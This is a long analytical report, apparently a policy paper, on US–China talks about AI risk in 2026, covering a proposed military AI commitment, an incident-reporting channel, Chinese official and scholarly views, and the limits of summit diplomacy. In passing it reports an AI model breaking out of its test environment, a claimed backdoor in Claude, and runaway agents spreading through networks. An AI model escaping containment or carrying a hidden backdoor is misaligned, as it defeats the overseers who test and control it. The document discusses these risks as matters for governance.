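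The wider scope is a real advance, if China accepts it. Armed forces are much more likely to hand conventional decisions to software than nuclear ones, and the Lima statement did not cover conventional decisions. Bessent's version also covers nuclear weapons, since using one would surely count as a major military action. But it calls for human involvement rather than human control, which is a weaker requirement because an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is involved but hardly in control.

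The word "major" is a bigger problem, because it is harder to agree on than what counts as a nuclear weapon. A major action could be one that kills many people, uses a large force, or risks starting a war. A single shot at a reconnaissance aircraft is a small action by the first two tests but a very large one by the third. Rank might be a more workable test. If a country's own rules reserve a decision for a general, software could not make it in the general's place, though each government would still write its own rules.

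Outsiders cannot check either commitment. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a warship, but not the software that selects targets, and a navy could change that software soon after an inspection. This matters less for nuclear weapons, because leaders already have strong reasons to keep the decision to use them to themselves. In a conventional battle, waiting for human approval may mean losing the ship, so commanders have more reason to cheat.

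### A destroyer in the South China Sea

Suppose an American destroyer is patrolling the South China Sea, and its captain switches an AI defence system to automatic. Three Chinese drones fly towards the ship, and the system shoots them down without further human approval.

The Lima statement does not apply here, since no nuclear weapon is involved. Bessent's second and third versions would probably allow the action, because it is small and nobody dies. His first version would forbid it, unless switching the system on an hour earlier counts as human involvement. Neither navy is likely to accept such a strict reading. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may not react in time.

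Suppose the system also identifies which Chinese warship launched the drones and fires eight missiles at it, again without human approval. The ship has a crew of 300, and sinking it could start a war. This is the clearest example of a strike that the new commitment would forbid but the Lima statement would not.

All three versions would rule out an attack that no human approved. But they would permit one if the system first showed an officer the target and gave her ten seconds to press "approve", even if that left her no time to find out that the computer had mistaken a coastguard vessel for a warship.

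Beijing could not tell these two attacks apart, because the missiles would look the same. Washington could offer a recording of the officer's decision, but Chinese investigators would have little reason to trust it.

Large numbers of small attacks are also difficult to classify. If the ship released 200 drones and each chose one truck on shore to destroy, a lawyer could call this 200 minor actions, even though the country under attack would consider it a single major attack.

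### The exchange due in November

Expectations for the November session of the Dialogue were fairly high on the Chinese side. In early October Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue in November will discuss") cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its sources said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November. The article suggests three subjects:

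- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them does not
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and bring in more countries

The second subject goes further than anything in the September texts. It is also evidence against the idea that Beijing had insisted on a vague "communication channel" to avoid a duty to report, although an article of this kind is not a negotiating position.

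Officials said less about the Dialogue's schedule. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the Dialogue. A week later the governments still had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the caption to an opinion article in Caixin still described the next session as set for November.

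By 5 December there was no public record that the session had taken place. The two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting itself as the session, which would fit Bessent's remark, but the Chinese readout does not mention the Dialogue. A secret session is possible but unlikely, since both sides promptly announced the September talks in New York. Most probably the session was delayed. If so, the governments missed the only date they had set for the Dialogue, while the Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance.

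### The incident channel

The incident channel was apparently not working either. In mid-November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, and EconoTimes found that the details missing from the September texts were still not public. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel had opened or been tested.

The delay also matters for military AI. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for reporting, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If the destroyer's system had fired because of a software fault, Washington would have needed to explain that to Beijing within minutes.

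### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent had mentioned the meeting in his 10 November speech and called the leaders' contacts "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). After Shenzhen, he said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

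The plans officials had outlined were mostly about trade. AsiaOne expected the leaders to finish work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports on each side, and to decide the future of the tariff truce. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had already agreed in Shenzhen to continue the truce. The promised action plan for the relationship might include AI, but the Chinese readout gives no deadline for the plan. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced an AI agenda for Miami, a new date for the Dialogue or a written version of the military commitment.

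## How China reads American AI policy

Chinese officials describe American AI policy as an attempt to protect a lead at China's expense, and continued to do so after the two leaders agreed to hold talks in May 2026. Chinese scholars mostly share the complaint, but disagree about whether talks on AI safety are a trap and whether China should be racing the United States at all.

### Officials, state media and scholars

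Public statements by ministers and ministry spokespeople commit the government to some extent. They are good evidence of Beijing's position but weak evidence of its motives. Editorials in state newspapers commit nobody, but they show which arguments the Communist Party is willing to circulate. Scholars at universities and institutes are the best source for the reasoning behind a position, and they sometimes criticise their own government. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that they are worth reading because Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and grows partly out of debates among scholars.

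Foreign reports often confuse official Chinese statements with newspaper editorials. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) traces the harsher phrase "Cold War playbook" to a Global Times editorial. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the Cold War charge to Beijing.

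Stan also reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony, but the Global Times, which carried the remark, had probably reused an older statement. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry used nearly the same words about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

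### The official line from 2025 to late 2026

Beijing's reply to the AI Action Plan was mild. The day after its release, Guo said that countries should share the benefits of AI and not emphasize "confrontation and competition", and he called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*, 2025). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes him repeating that call word for word fourteen months later, in his answer about Amodei. This time, although the New York talks were six days away, he called the competition "vicious" and added the charge of fearmongering.

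Chinese leaders usually object to chip controls and blocs in general terms. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). This could apply to export controls as well as to groups such as Pax Silica. A month earlier, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries" and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Americans make a similar complaint about China, and some in Washington see the World AI Cooperation Organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica.

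China's language was sharper when Washington threatened particular companies. In April, Guo called the American accusations of distillation "utterly groundless" and urged the United States to stop "technological coercion" (Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026)). On 27 July, the Commerce Ministry called Bessent's threat of sanctions "a typical form of AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States materially harmed China's interests (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

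The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. It added that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for the accusation of distillation to be plausible. This last point has some force, because Fable 5, which Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled, came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was off the market for part of that time. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* notes that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the argument that distillation is widespread is more useful to a company that has distilled a model.

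The July statement ended with a call for more dialogue on AI. After Xi's visit to Washington, officials spoke mostly about such dialogue. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep communicating through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

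On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further, saying that the two countries had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". He was speaking to John Thornton of the Asia Society and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, private visitors who had just said they hoped for more cooperation on AI. His proposal is hard to reconcile with Mao's remark in June, because two powers that draft rules for everyone are treating AI as the domain of major countries.

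The tone softened only after the September summit. The Commerce Ministry made its harshest statements between May, when the leaders agreed to resume talks, and the summit.

### Containment and self-reliance

Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, thinks the race with China distorts American AI policy. He told the Global Times that politicians in Washington fear China will catch up if they regulate AI or slow it down, so their focus on containing China crowds out concern for safety and long-term risks. He also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. That weekend, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is good evidence for Xin's argument about the race.

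Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, accused Amodei of seeking cooperation from China while trying to weaken it. The two aims don't strictly contradict each other, since Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while denying each other military technology. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. Amodei's essay gives Beijing little answer, because he wants any slowdown by democracies to preserve the American lead. The essay is poor evidence of government policy, though, because Trump rejected its main proposal.

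Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), had earlier given a less China-centred account of American policy. In *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025), she treats the Action Plan mainly as a domestic program of deregulation, data centers and chip factories. She attributes much of it to the "tech right", conservative Silicon Valley investors and founders who distrust regulation, and she thinks Trump shares Biden's goal of American leadership but pursues it differently. Her reading is closer to the plan's text, most of which concerns the United States itself, than the claim that the plan's whole purpose is containment. By May 2026 she put more weight on rivalry, describing a shift in Washington towards "strategic competition" in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*.

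State media also say that containment will fail. In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, called American technological isolation ineffective, and Global Times' *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025) made the same argument. A less triumphant Global Times commentary from July 2026, quoted by Asia Times (2026), argued that Washington no longer expected to eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

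Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that further curbs will only make the country more self-sufficient. Beijing would have no reason to protest against the curbs if that were their only effect, so more plausibly they hurt Chinese laboratories now and help Chinese chipmakers later. Even this overstates the effect of American policy. Beijing kept most of the H200 chips out when Washington offered them, so Chinese leaders evidently want self-reliance whether or not the United States forces it on them.

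### The talks as an opening or a trap

The idea that Trump's deal-making gives Beijing an opening is easier to find in American analysis, such as Chris McGuire's, than in Chinese writing. Chinese scholars make the point more politely. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University wrote that its value for AI lay in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue, and that it had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety between the two countries, according to AI Safety in China.

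Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, expected the opening to be brief. He argued in July that Trump wanted talks because of the midterm elections in early November, and that containment would become more obvious after the vote. He predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology or export controls. The United States made no such concessions, and his prediction about the clauses was mostly right. The American rule on remote access to chips came two weeks after the elections, which fits his argument, but the Megaspeed scandal explains the timing at least as well.

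Chen also believes that the United States is using the talks to write global rules that would hold other countries back. Thorbecke reports that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian gave a similar warning before the September talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan favours talks but wants them confined to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She fears that "AI security" could otherwise become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

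The worry is reasonable, since Washington has often justified export controls on security grounds and Bessent spoke in May of rolling out American values to the world. So far the Dialogue has not limited any Chinese developer, but Beijing might later disclose information that Washington could use against one. If China reported that criminals had used Kimi K3 to attack a bank, for example, the report could help American banks defend themselves, but it would also give Washington a new argument for sanctions on Moonshot.

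Xiao (2026), who supports the talks, puts some of the blame on Beijing. She writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had asked for substantive technical discussions without publicly setting out an agenda, which left the Americans to shape one. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

### "AI Plus" and the race to human-level AI

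Chinese policy gives more attention to getting existing AI into use than to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Many Americans nonetheless assume that China is racing to build AGI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an analysis from a Washington group that studies technological competition, reports that the government's "AI Plus" initiative aims for AI agents and new-generation smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The state planning commission and the industry ministry are central to carrying out the initiative, and local officials have their own reasons to show results.

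Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, defended this approach at a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026. He said China's advantage lay in its many factories and cost-conscious business owners and was "never about building the largest model". If AI helps a factory make fewer faulty parts, the owner profits directly. Zhu expects the companies that install and maintain such systems to earn more than those that make the models.

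Leading Chinese laboratories describe ambitions beyond factory software. According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently discussed AGI in public, emphasizing long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. DeepSeek's reported plan for an 8-trillion-parameter model also suggests such ambitions. Chinese developers' safety practices lag behind these statements. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year.

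Xiao herself rejects the idea of an AI race, both as a description and as a goal. According to AI Safety in China, she argues that the idea hides how much the two countries' AI depends on each other, weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust. The Global Times commentary of July 2026, by contrast, took the race for granted and predicted that it would move to "more specific and hard-fought fronts".

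These positions can be reconciled, since a government can subsidise AI in factories while private laboratories pursue AGI, and better models would help the factories too. It is less clear whether Beijing would make sacrifices to reach AGI first. Its handling of the H200 suggests that it would not, at least for now. It left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong warehouses when China's best-known laboratory was short of computing power, which a government rushing to AGI would be unlikely to do. But the stockpile fits another explanation equally well, which is that Beijing may be preparing for a longer race in which dependence on American chips would be a weakness.

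Neither explanation implies that China wants to slow down. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk. According to SCSP, he began with hostile forces that use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up public opinion, and he recommended stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology. SCSP concludes that Americans mostly argue about safety and speed, whereas Chinese officials are more concerned with combining speed with political control. This makes Xi's calls for "human control" of AI harder to interpret, because he may partly mean control by the party.

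### What China accepted, reworded and refused

China's conduct is a better test of these readings than its rhetoric.

| American proposal or demand | China's response |
|---|---|
| official talks on AI risks | accepted in May 2026 |
| a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents | agreed in September to a "communication channel" |
| "super intelligence" as the name for AI | kept the ordinary Chinese word in its own statements |
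| a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | no public confirmation |
| human involvement in major military actions | no public confirmation |
| an end to distillation of American models | denied the accusation and threatened countermeasures |
| purchases of the H200 | let in only a small share |

China may not have asked for the change to "communication channel", but its rejection of the name "super intelligence" is clearer. In November, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV put the Chinese term for "super intelligence" in quotation marks when it reported Bessent's plans for Shenzhen (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026)).

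China also retaliated while preparing for the talks. *Beijing hits back at US sanctions on tech giants* (Macau Daily Times, 2026) reports that in June China restricted exports to ten American military-related companies after the United States barred some leading Chinese technology companies from defence contracts. Chinese authorities have also raised security objections to American models. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

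The belief that Washington wants to contain China explains the refusals well, all of which involve Chinese companies or their supplies. It explains less well why Beijing agreed to talks and an incident channel, since a government convinced that safety talks were a trap would probably have stayed away. Beijing accepted the proposals that placed no duty on its developers or armed forces, as almost any government would, whether or not it was suspicious.

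### How far commentary represents decision-makers

AI Safety in China, which summarises many of these scholars' work for foreign readers, cautions that they help shape the debate but do not state official policy. The best-known of them are also unusually interested in cooperation. Xiao and her colleague Sun Chenghao work at the Tsinghua center that has met with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and they publish in English, hoping to persuade their readers. SCSP argues that the security and industrial ministries have much more power than the small Chinese community that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Chen Yixin's essay is therefore better evidence of how decision-makers think than the scholars' articles, even though he wrote it for publication.

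The Global Times misleads in the other direction. A reader who took its editorial on Amodei as a guide to policy would not have expected He Lifeng to discuss AI with Bessent in New York a week later. The scholars' essays, by contrast, were a good guide to what Beijing would accept. In May, Xiao and Cai both recommended that the two governments set up ways to communicate about AI incidents, and in September the governments agreed to do so. But Bessent made that proposal in New York, so the agreement is not evidence that the essays influenced Beijing.

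## Prospects for an AI risk agreement between the two leaders

Trump and Xi have shown they can start talks on AI risk at short notice, but their officials have made less progress on the detailed work between summits. The two governments could fairly easily name the people who would answer an emergency call. They are very unlikely to limit AI development, because neither seems to want a limit and neither could easily check what the other was doing.

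### How summits produce agreements

A summit gives officials a deadline for having something to announce. Two ministries that have argued over an item for months must then settle it, drop it or publish a vaguer version. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, calls summits a strong incentive for government departments to finish such items.

A meeting between the leaders can act as a deadline for the AI talks. On 17 September, a week before the leaders met in Washington, ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described the timing, participants and agenda of the talks as unsettled. Bessent and He Lifeng met three days later, and by 26 September both governments had published an agreement. But when the leaders met again in November, the Dialogue session due that month apparently still didn't take place.

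Leaders can also settle unrelated issues in one deal. A commerce official can offer China a chip licence but not a tariff cut, and a diplomat can offer neither. In a single meeting at Busan, Trump and Xi traded concessions on rare earths, tariffs and an export rule.

Before the May summit, the political scientist Ian Bremmer described a riskier exchange, in which Xi could help Trump with Iran and ask him in return to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence. The usual American wording is that it "does not support" independence. Harding reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the summit that policy on Taiwan was unchanged. But Trump had called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", which made such an exchange plausible.

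### AI risk beside the other issues

The table shows where AI risk stood among the leaders' main subjects in autumn 2026. Most of the other entries come from Harding's September paper and the one he wrote after the Beijing summit.

| Issue | Position in autumn 2026 | How outsiders can check progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | both sides preparing cuts on about $30 billion of imports | published tariff rates |
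| Farm purchases | China promised at least $17 billion a year through 2028, on top of soybeans | trade statistics |
| Aircraft | China promised to buy 200 from Boeing | orders and deliveries |
| Rare earths | China promised to address American concerns about shortages | export figures |
| Taiwan | a White House review was holding up an arms package worth over $14 billion | approval or further delay |
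| AI risk | both sides agreed to the Dialogue and the incident channel | dates of sessions; the channel's use may stay secret |

AI risk has no group like soybean farmers or aircraft workers to complain when a deal falls through. It is also a poor bargaining chip. China can hurt American farmers by withholding soybean orders, but refusing to discuss runaway AI agents leaves its own networks exposed as well. That is a good reason to keep AI risk separate from trade, but only while both governments feel threatened, because a government that feels safer can demand concessions in return for its cooperation.

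Even purchase commitments, which are easy to verify, have been delayed or put in doubt. Harding writes that Chinese soybean buying had only recently picked up by September, and Politico had reported in July that the Boeing deal was "falling apart" because China feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict. A promise to report AI accidents would be much easier to break unnoticed.

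### The case that this style helps

In April 2025, during the tariff conflict, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Trump's dealmaking might create "unexpected openings" for cooperation with Beijing, because he had based agreements in his first term more on shared interests than on shared values. They also argued that an administration less concerned with promoting a liberal world order would have fewer quarrels with China over human rights, and so fewer obstacles to a narrow deal on AI. They took Trump's remark in January about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control of it.

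A president can also overrule agencies that disagree. In November 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council pushed through a chip rule despite the apparent reluctance of the Commerce Department, which issued it. Trump could likewise order the department to lend CAISI's experts to the Dialogue. But he could also quickly cancel the Dialogue, so the argument holds only as long as he stays committed to it.

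Frequent meetings give officials repeated chances to finish their work. If they cannot agree on a definition of an AI incident before one summit, they can try again before the next. Biden and Xi met in person only three times as presidents, about a year apart. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, written before the 2026 summits, considered contact between the leaders especially important because both governments had become so personalized.

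The argument about toughness goes back to Richard Nixon, who met Mao Zedong in Beijing in 1972. The historian Rana Mitter notes that the United States did not formally recognize Mao's government at the time. Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so his critics found it hard to call him soft. Trump has similar protection. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, praises the idea of AI agreements with China and suggests they could win him the Nobel Peace Prize. To address worries about cheating, it proposes relying on technical verification rather than trust. The praise is partisan, but it suggests that some of Trump's supporters would defend a deal. That support is untested because he has not yet made a significant concession on AI.

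Some advocates want to go much further. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi sign a treaty banning the development of unsafe AI. Trade talks could bring such a proposal to people able to act on it, but would not help them decide which AI is unsafe.

### The case that it hinders

Critics most often complain that summit commitments are vague and easy to reverse. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their countries' companies. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement, though less vague than the September texts, soon failed.

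Lonergan (2026) offers the best reply in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She accepts that the Dialogue and the incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification, but argues for judging them as confidence-building measures instead of arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A vague commitment can do this, but only if officials use it.

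Trump's remarks make an agreement less likely. On 22 September, two days after the New York talks, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and compared concern about AI safety to what he calls hoaxes. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this public rejection with what Trump's officials were discussing. Chinese negotiators know that an American negotiator who proposes a rule cannot be sure the president will support it.

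There may also be too few technical staff. A team with three weeks to prepare an announcement will tend to choose something it can state in a sentence, whereas agreeing on a test for hacking ability may take months. Two inexpensive proposals would not require a summit. Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants governments to use AI companies' expertise while watching for their self-interest. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, suggests inviting public comment, as Washington did in June for the Board of Trade.

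Washington has not so far traded chips for safety promises, as some feared it would. The risk that it will give up safety demands to protect a trade deal deserves as much attention. If Beijing refused to explain an attack by a Chinese AI agent a week before it was due to announce a large order for American soybeans, Bessent, who handles both subjects, might drop the matter without anyone outside the talks knowing.

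A crisis over another issue could stop the AI talks. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. It could suspend the AI talks too if Trump released the arms package for Taiwan. Chatham House's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2026) advised Trump in May to concede little on Taiwan while pursuing the two countries' shared interest in AI safety. That is sensible advice, but it would work only if Beijing also kept the two issues separate.

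Congress is a smaller obstacle to the talks than it may seem. The Dialogue is not a treaty, which would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so Trump can continue it without a vote. Congress does control CAISI's budget and could take away the president's power over chip licences. Losing that power might even help, since a president who cannot offer chips is less likely to let them dominate talks about safety.

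### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters in 2025 were right to expect frequent meetings and no treaty. Many commentators were too pessimistic about talks.

The clearest odds come from websites that combine many people's predictions. Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump and Xi Jinping next meet in person* covered the prospect of a meeting in 2025. On Metaculus, a larger site, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covered treaties. The last row of the table comes from a tiny betting market, Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*.

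| Question | Forecast | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the leaders meet before 2026? | 88% | they met in October 2025 |
| Will both countries sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development? (early 2025) | 1% by 2025, 35% by 2030 | no treaty |
| Will both be party to such a treaty? (mid-2025) | 19% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | no treaty |
| Will Washington announce an AI safety channel by 22 May 2026? (13 May) | 38–65% | Bessent announced talks on 14 May |

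The two treaty forecasts differ partly because a country can sign a treaty without ratifying it and becoming a party. Neither the Dialogue nor the incident channel controls or monitors AI development, so the forecasts for 2030 are still unresolved. The early forecast came from only 19 people. The betting market had seven traders and $72 in bets, and its price mainly shows that well-informed people could reasonably disagree the day before the summit. Even the market's result was debatable, because its rules required a "definitive" announcement and the White House left the talks out of its fact sheet.

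Written predictions are harder to score. In 2025 the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* doubted that the administration would agree to substantive talks on global AI governance. That was correct about the United Nations, but the administration proved willing to hold bilateral talks with China. In early 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* described cooperation with China as "anathema" to many in the American AI industry and government. That was probably a fair account of opinion at the time but a poor guide to the next few months. As late as 10 September, ten days before the New York talks, Thorbecke wrote that most people assumed cooperation with Beijing on the risks of advanced AI was impossible.

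Werbach's forecast in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) was more accurate. He thought the two countries might cooperate on the safety of advanced models and how to assess them, though neither would give up using AI for hacking or spying. A year later, Bessent put testing practices on his agenda. The Asia Society has also been right so far in predicting that the summits would steady the relationship and that a major technology agreement was unlikely.

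Brundage and Werner correctly predicted an opening, which is some evidence that Trump's style helps. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because he had the same style throughout 2025, when there were no official AI talks. Officials became interested after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them in April 2026. Trump's style probably let them respond quickly, since he could agree to talks without first drawing up a policy on global governance. The agreement's missing details fit the critics' case just as well.

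### Expert judgments after the 2026 summits

NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that experts saw little chance that the leaders' meeting in Washington would change the pattern of competition and mistrust over AI.

Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, accuses both leaders and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" at the summit. AI executives attended the state dinner for Xi the same week OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. Prescott suspects that the hotline may be no more than Bessent and He Lifeng phoning each other. He is right about the lack of detail, but he gives the summit too little credit. Before it, only Washington had publicly endorsed the channel, but afterwards both governments had, in nearly identical words.

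In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes that the channel is unlikely to be useful because China finds it hard to share information and communicate in a crisis. He sees no prospect of binding rules on both countries and thinks the best realistic result is for each government to understand the other's position on AI safety. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called the whole summit "pageantry and procrastination".

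Others were more hopeful. The experts Lim and Kok consulted after the New York talks saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis communication (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Unnamed analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI talks might matter more in the long run than the trade results.

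The two camps disagree mainly about whether modest talks are worth having, and less about what the leaders achieved. Bresnick's best case is close to the purpose Lonergan thinks the talks should serve. Prescott worries that the appearance of progress will replace real safeguards. Regular working meetings between summits would best address his concern, but there was no public sign of any by early December.

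Reactions after Shenzhen were similar. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts warned that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test the friendlier relationship. These reactions mainly concern the truce, but the same negotiators handle AI, so the Dialogue would probably be interrupted if the truce collapsed.

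### The next steps, from easiest to hardest

The table ranks five possible steps by how much each government would have to reveal or give up.

| Step | American interest | Chinese interest | What each side would need to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name contact points | agreed to the channel | agreed to the channel | that somebody answers at any hour |
| 2. Define a reportable incident | Bessent's reference to national security | people involved in the talks want reporting rules | that the other side hides nothing serious |
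| 3. Exchange testing methods | on Bessent's November agenda | the same people want to grade AI risks together | that both get similar scores for the same model |
| 4. Act together against criminal misuse | Bessent's proposed protocol | Xi's call to prevent misuse jointly | that warnings are true and lead to action |
| 5. Limit development | some companies, but not Trump | little beyond scholars' remarks | how much computing power each side uses, and for what |

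Contact points come first because naming an office reveals almost nothing. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, with help from CAISI, for the United States and the Foreign Ministry, with the internet regulator, for China. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear risk channel. But Karson and Koh made the proposal soon after the May summit, and the Treasury's leading role since then makes the State Department a less likely choice.

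They prefer civilian offices because political disputes disrupt military channels more. The existing defence telephone link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow if an AI agent is spreading through a power company's network. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Regular test messages would therefore confirm that the new channel was staffed, but not that officials would answer it in a crisis.

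A definition is harder to agree on because it commits both governments to reporting embarrassing incidents. Karson and Koh propose covering any single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would include an agent shutting down hospitals across a province, but probably not a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal.

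Some threshold for warnings is necessary. According to Axios, as cited by Prescott, AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases of unexpected model behaviour. If there were 20,000 cases and one in 1,000 met the threshold, Beijing would receive 20 warnings, which its staff could handle. If one in ten did, it would receive 2,000 and might miss the important one.

Karson and Koh would exclude attacks that clearly come from a state, but in the first hours it may be unclear who is behind an attack. A better rule would be to report first and argue about blame later. China's interest seems real, since its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Neither side could prove that the other had reported everything, but each could compare the warnings it received with incidents that later became public. This check would work better on American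 companies because China's press is less free to expose failures.

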